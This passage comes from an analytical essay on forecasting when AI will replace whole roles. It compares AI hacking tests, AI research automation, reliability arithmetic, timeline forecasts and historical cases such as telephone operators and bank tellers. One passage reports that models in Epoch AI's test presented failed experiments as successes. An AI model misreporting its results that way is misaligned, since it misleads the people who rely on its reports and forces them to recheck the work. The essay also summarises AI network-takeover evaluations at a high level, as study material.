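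This is good evidence that those models could not reliably produce an important new method on demand, but weaker evidence that people would have done better under the same conditions. Epoch AI chose a method that had succeeded, and researchers have many ideas that fail before they find one worth publishing. A fairer comparison would give several human researchers the same goal, budget and time, and count how many matched the published gain.

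The test also goes out of date quickly, because a published method soon enters the training data of new models. Two newer models had already been trained on information about this one. They did better without fully solving the task, but their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented the method.

Kinniment and colleagues found a gap between tasks with checkable answers and tasks that call for judgement. The low scores of the models that had not seen the method fit this finding, since inventing a method means judging which ideas are worth trying. The gap also explains how AI can double the pace of research without replacing researchers. People choose the questions and discard bad answers, while AI does much more of the work in between.

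### Why hacking moved first

In hacking, a model that tries to enter a network finds out almost immediately whether it has succeeded, and can use the result to choose its next move. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, so the work had much in common with research. The main difference was that the network's responses showed when an idea was wrong.

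A researcher who proposes a new training method may wait weeks for a large experiment to finish and still not know whether the method helped. The model may improve on one test and get worse on another, or the gain may disappear at a larger scale.

The cost of another attempt differs even more. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 100 attempts on Zero Energy would cost about $17,000, while testing 100 research ideas would cost $100 million if each took a $1 million training run. Someone who can afford only a few attempts has to choose them well, which is still hard for AI.

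Hacking and AI research require little physical work, which helps explain why both have moved faster than laboratory biology. But large experiments run on computer chips can slow research much as laboratory work does, because adding AI workers does not make a training run finish sooner. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as AI removes other limits.

Developers' priorities are a less convincing explanation. According to The Decoder, AISI sees AI's growing skill at hacking largely as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. Those improvements also help with research.

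Part of hacking's lead also comes from what the tests measure. Zero Energy is one long task with a fixed goal, while full automation of AI research means replacing an entire staff. A criminal group also has to choose victims, avoid the police and collect the money, and AISI tested none of this. Retrying is also riskier against a real company than in a test, because one clumsy attempt can alert the defenders. In April, AISI was planning tests on networks with active monitoring and a live response to attacks. If success rates fall sharply on those, unaided hacking is less advanced than Zero Energy suggests.

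### What research would need

AI could get better at judging which ideas are promising, but research might also become more like hacking if ideas became easier to test. Suppose AI proposes 1,000 ideas, of which ten work, and a small experiment passes 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. That leaves about 58 ideas for full-size testing, eight of them good. If the small experiment passed only 1% of the bad ideas, about 18 would remain, including the same eight good ones.

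Either experiment would let AI find eight good methods without being any better at proposing them. But small experiments often mislead, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Whether AI can replace researchers' judgement therefore depends partly on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones, which a test of AI's ability alone would not measure.

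AI's reports would also have to become more reliable. If a model presents a failed experiment as a success, as models did in Epoch AI's test, someone has to check the work before building on it. Exaggerated reports are less of a problem in hacking, where there is a clear test of whether a takeover succeeded, than in research, where people often read only the report.

Researchers would also have to hand over decisions about what to study and when to stop. In OpenAI's data up to August, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. That suggests people were still making these decisions, but the share of text is a poor measure because a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence. AI could be making many such decisions before the share rose noticeably.

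## How well the indicators forecast a switch

Forecasting when AI will replace a person in a role requires estimating how well AI does the work, how well it must do the work before the person becomes unnecessary, how fast it is approaching that level, and how long organisations will then take to act. Forecasters who agree about what AI does today can still predict dates that are years apart.

### How sensitive the date is

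Suppose a role has 50 independent steps, and AI has to get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step with probability *s*, it completes the whole role with probability *s*^50. Suppose also that its failure rate per step halves every six months.

| Success per step | Success on all 50 steps | Months from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 0 |
| 98% | 36% | 8 |
| 99% | 61% | 14 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 34 |

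Six months before the date in the first row, AI would have completed all 50 steps only 0.5% of the time. Someone counting finished jobs would have seen almost none, less than two years before AI finished most of them.

If *f*₀ is today's failure rate per step, *f*₁ is the rate the employer can accept, and *H* is the halving time in months, then

months to wait = *H* × log₂(*f*₀ / *f*₁).

Misjudging either failure rate by a factor of two shifts the forecast date by one halving time, which is six months here. Misjudging the halving time changes the whole wait in proportion. The next table shows how many months the failure rate would take to fall from 8% to each of three possible thresholds.

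| Success the employer needs | Halving every 4 months | Halving every 6 months | Halving every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 9 | 14 | 28 |
| 95% | 23 | 34 | 68 |
| 99% | 32 | 48 | 96 |

The threshold depends on how easily the employer can check the result. Suppose an attempt by AI costs $50, a check costs $30, and a person does the job for $400. If the employer always recognises a failure and each attempt is independent of the others, a finished job costs $80 divided by the success rate. AI is then cheaper than the person once it succeeds more than 20% of the time, about four months after the first row. An employer who cannot tell good work from bad might need a 99% success rate, and would wait four years.

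The time organisations need to prepare may overlap with this wait. AT&T took two to three years to prepare a telephone exchange for dialling. An employer with a similar amount to reorganise, who started when AI succeeded 8% of the time, would be ready at about the time AI reached 95%. An employer who waited for 95% before starting would switch two to three years later. Economic models tend to simplify this stage. Epoch AI's *GATE*, for example, includes costs that slow investment in chips and other capital, but it treats the set of tasks as fixed, so firms in the model never redesign jobs around new tasks.

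### When failures cluster or one step stalls

Suppose instead that AI fails at every step in 4% of cases and gets each step right about 99% of the time in the rest. Its average success rate per step is still 95%, but it now completes the whole role in 57% of cases, instead of 8%. If the failure rate per step in the other cases keeps halving every six months, AI completes the whole role in 61% of cases after about a month and 95% after about 34 months, but it never reaches 99% because it still fails in the same 4% of cases. Clustering therefore brings replacement forward for employers who can tolerate some failures and may postpone it indefinitely for those who can't, unless they can identify the cases where AI will fail and send them to a person.

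A single step that does not improve has a similar effect. If AI's success rate on one step stays at 50%, AI can complete at most half of the jobs, even when its average across all 50 steps is 99%. If it always fails at that step, it completes no jobs. If a new model solved the step 34 months later, success on the whole role would jump from zero to 95%.

Designing useful tests of AI may be a step like this in AI research. METR's staff have so far given models a score of zero at it, so a forecaster has no rate of improvement to extrapolate and has to guess the date.

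Most roles also mix kinds of work in which AI's abilities differ widely. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Horizons have lately grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, if AI's horizons for a role's easiest and hardest kinds of work differed a thousandfold, AI would reach the hardest three years after the easiest, even if it improved equally fast at both.

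### How one group's forecast moved

Forecasts from the AI Futures Project show how much these choices matter. One of the group's milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI system so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one.

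A simple extrapolation separates the effects of the two changes. With a starting horizon of one hour and 2,000 working hours in a year, the old assumptions give a wait of 69 months. The shorter doubling time alone reduces it to 50 months, and lowering the threshold from three years to one then reduces it to 44. The shorter doubling time shortened the wait by about three times as much as the lower threshold did, although the threshold change looks larger.

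By August the group preferred a different measure, because nobody knew which time horizon, if any, corresponded to an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses the number of times faster engineers work with AI. The paper's term for this is uplift, which here means a ratio of speeds rather than a difference in success rates. In its simplest model, the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the doubling time was five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to a twentyfold speed-up. Lifland and colleagues also discuss other values for each input, and the table shows the effect of changing one of them.

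| Assumption changed | Date of an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| It takes a 32-fold speed-up, not 20-fold | September 2028 |
| The excess doubles every 3.5 months, not 5 | November 2027 |
| Engineers are already 4 times as fast, not twice | September 2027 |
| Engineers are only 1.04 times as fast | Spring 2030 |

The present speed-up matters most, and nobody can measure it well. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. The 1.04 figure, which Kokotajlo treats as a lower bound, comes from METR's troubled trial with programmers. The three forecasters looked at the same evidence, and the median dates in their full forecasts were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

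Then METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself had accelerated progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They all now expect that some time in 2027 there will be AI systems so good at research that a company would choose them over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their simple methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but several of these methods use Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

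Both milestones compare AI alone with people who have no AI. In the three-year example, AI passed that point while the employer still earned more by keeping the person. Even if these forecasts are right, a company might keep its engineers and researchers for some time after AI reaches the milestones.

### Scoring the indicators on three past changes

Telephone operators, bank tellers and the hacking results of 2026 provide a rough test of five common indicators. The scores for the two older cases are based on the nearest equivalent of each indicator that someone could have measured at the time.

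| Indicator | Telephone operators | Bank tellers | Hacking in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure index | Right size, no date | About 40 years early | Does not apply |
| Uplift | Too thin to score | Misleading | Too thin to score |
| Time horizon | About 30 years early | Too thin to score | Right direction, too slow |
| Real-work test | Useful | Missed the decline | Useful if it gave partial scores |
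| Cost per finished job | Useful | Decades early | No warning of the first success |

In 1917, AT&T's engineers calculated something like an exposure index when they worked out which calls a mechanical exchange could connect. They were right about the share of operators it would replace, but their calculation didn't predict when this would happen. For bank tellers, the same approach would have been about forty years early. An index that scores occupations also doesn't measure whether AI can take over a network.

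For tellers, the closest equivalent of uplift is the number of staff a branch needed. That number fell by more than a third while total employment held up, so a forecaster would have concluded that machines were helping tellers and would continue to. There are no comparable figures for operators. For hacking, the best evidence comes from AI working alone.

A time horizon for telephone switching would have measured the most complex call a machine could connect unaided. Strowger's switch could handle a local call by 1889, thirty years before AT&T installed its first dial telephones. Tellers' work consists of many short transactions, so task length would probably have been a weak indicator for it. In hacking, AISI's trend was rising steeply before the 2026 results, but newer models repeatedly exceeded it.

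Forecasts from other time-horizon trends have also been too slow. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (April 2026), Lee calculated that if horizons doubled every six or seven months, models would manage week-long tasks some time in 2027. METR's new tests indicate that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level by November 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers questions that a model must answer without writing out its reasoning. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that horizons on such questions would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra's horizon is already around 15 to 40 minutes.

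Imprecise measurements affect forecasts less than changes in the trend do. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 8 or 20 hours. If horizons double every four months, they grow from 8 to 20 hours in only about five months. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human task times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals slightly less than five months of growth.

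Tests on real work were a better guide for telephone operators. AT&T's early trials correctly showed that mechanical switching was not yet good enough, and cost per call explained why large cities would convert first. But neither indicator could have predicted that the last exchange would not convert until 1978. Both indicators failed for tellers, because cash machines were cheaper than tellers long before the jobs declined, and tests of the machines would not have detected the fall in branch visits.

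In hacking, the average number of steps completed gave advance warning of a switch, at least on AISI's easier network, but the number of complete takeovers did not. Cost per takeover can't be calculated until a model succeeds once, so it can only track what happens afterwards.

Three cases are too few to rank the indicators confidently, and two of them look clearer with hindsight than they did at the time. A forecaster in 1975 would have had no particular reason to count branch visits. Still, tests that report costs under real working conditions seem the best guide when a machine takes over the work itself. None of the five indicators would have predicted a decline that began because customers no longer needed the work.

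### Signs that come from use

One possible sign of a switch in progress is a rise in the share of AI's work that employers accept without human review. At the software company that doubled its output, the share of code changes with no human reviewer rose from 11% to 32%. A rise like this may mean that AI has become more reliable, or only that the reviewers can't keep up. To tell which, the employer would have to check a random sample of the unreviewed work.

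Another sign of a switch is growing delegation. Anthropic's Economic Index classifies conversations with Claude by whether users hand over a task or work on it with the model. A shift towards handing tasks over would suggest that people contribute less during the work, but a conversation log ends before the user checks, edits or discards the result. The mix can also change because new users arrive with simpler tasks. The index is therefore better evidence of which tasks people are willing to delegate than of which roles are close to replacement.

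Data from inside an AI company can be more specific. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% six months earlier. Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast. If the share keeps growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100% in early 2028. If instead the odds that Claude leads a piece of work keep multiplying at the same rate, the share passes 90% by February 2027, but the last few per cent could then take much longer and may include the most important decisions.

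Patel also notes that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of AI a day to over $7,000 during the summer. Spending is weaker evidence than delegation, since a researcher can run seven times as many agents without getting seven times as much done.

Hiring for the tasks that remain could provide an earlier sign than employment. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and the employer stops replacing them, headcount falls by only 19% in two years, but vacancies drop to zero at once. Vacancies for the bottleneck task are especially relevant. A firm that expects to need people to review AI's work will keep recruiting reviewers as output grows. If it stops, it may expect AI to do the reviewing, or it may have frozen hiring because sales are weak. The existing evidence, such as tentative signs of slower hiring of young workers in occupations exposed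 to AI, covers whole occupations and is too thin to show how well hiring predicts replacement.

### Who can see the data, and when

These signs reach different people at different times. An employer can see its own review and failure rates the same day. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, and some models never get a published time horizon. National statistics change only after many employers have acted.

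The age of a figure matters more when AI improves quickly. In the 50-step example, an AI that completed the role 36% of the time three months ago would now complete it 49% of the time. If the 36% figure were a year old, the current rate would be 78%.

Outsiders also depend on what companies agree to release. METR could not publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic, but it kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on what the company had removed. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told investors in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Ordinary employers rarely have a similar duty to disclose that they are about to hand a role over to AI, and they have good reason not to tell the people who do it.

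### The dispute over pace

People who disagree about when AI will replace whole roles often accept the same test results but differ over which obstacle will take longest to remove.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They give the example that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They think institutions can shorten such delays, so they are not predicting that every future delay will match past ones.

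Their position also relies on a gap between tasks with checkable results and open-ended ones. They had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

AT&T's sixty years of conversions support the premise about organisations. That premise is less convincing for AI companies, which can change their working methods quickly, and for criminals, who need nobody's approval. The premise about open-ended work fits METR's and Epoch AI's results, but a rejected paper or a failed takeover does not show how close the attempt came.

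Patel, by contrast, has shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main premise is that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI has advanced very quickly because it can check its answers. He thinks AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does, because an AI company mostly wants a method that works, whereas mathematicians want to understand why a result is true.

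Critics object that choosing what to measure is most of the research. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he helped fund, which found that better data explained more of the progress in early-stage training since 2019 than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

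The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a checkable goal is not enough on its own. Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method also had a numerical score, and the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. Patel concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and cannot replace his video editor. This is consistent with his forecast, because he expects AI to improve at research first and, through that research, at the rest soon afterwards.

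Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts this second stage. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree about whether AI can keep accelerating its own improvement with a fixed supply of chips and data.

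Suppose each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.5, the original gain eventually doubles, and if *r* is 0.9, it grows tenfold. At 1 or above, the gains never die out. People who disagree only modestly about *r* can therefore forecast either a useful acceleration or an explosion, and current data cannot settle who is right. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that a shortage of chips would stop any large speed-up, though a shortage could still do so later. Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. AI researchers could therefore lose their roles within a few years even if Erdil is right about everyone else.

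The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Most of its members' recent forecasts underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Most panel members expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would not solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054, but it did so in 2026. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that events they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, attributes his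 own slow forecasts largely to uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue.

But most forecasters also predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth, and so far they have been right. Their record is a good reason to expect new capabilities sooner than most forecasters predict, but a much weaker reason to expect employers to take less time to start using them.
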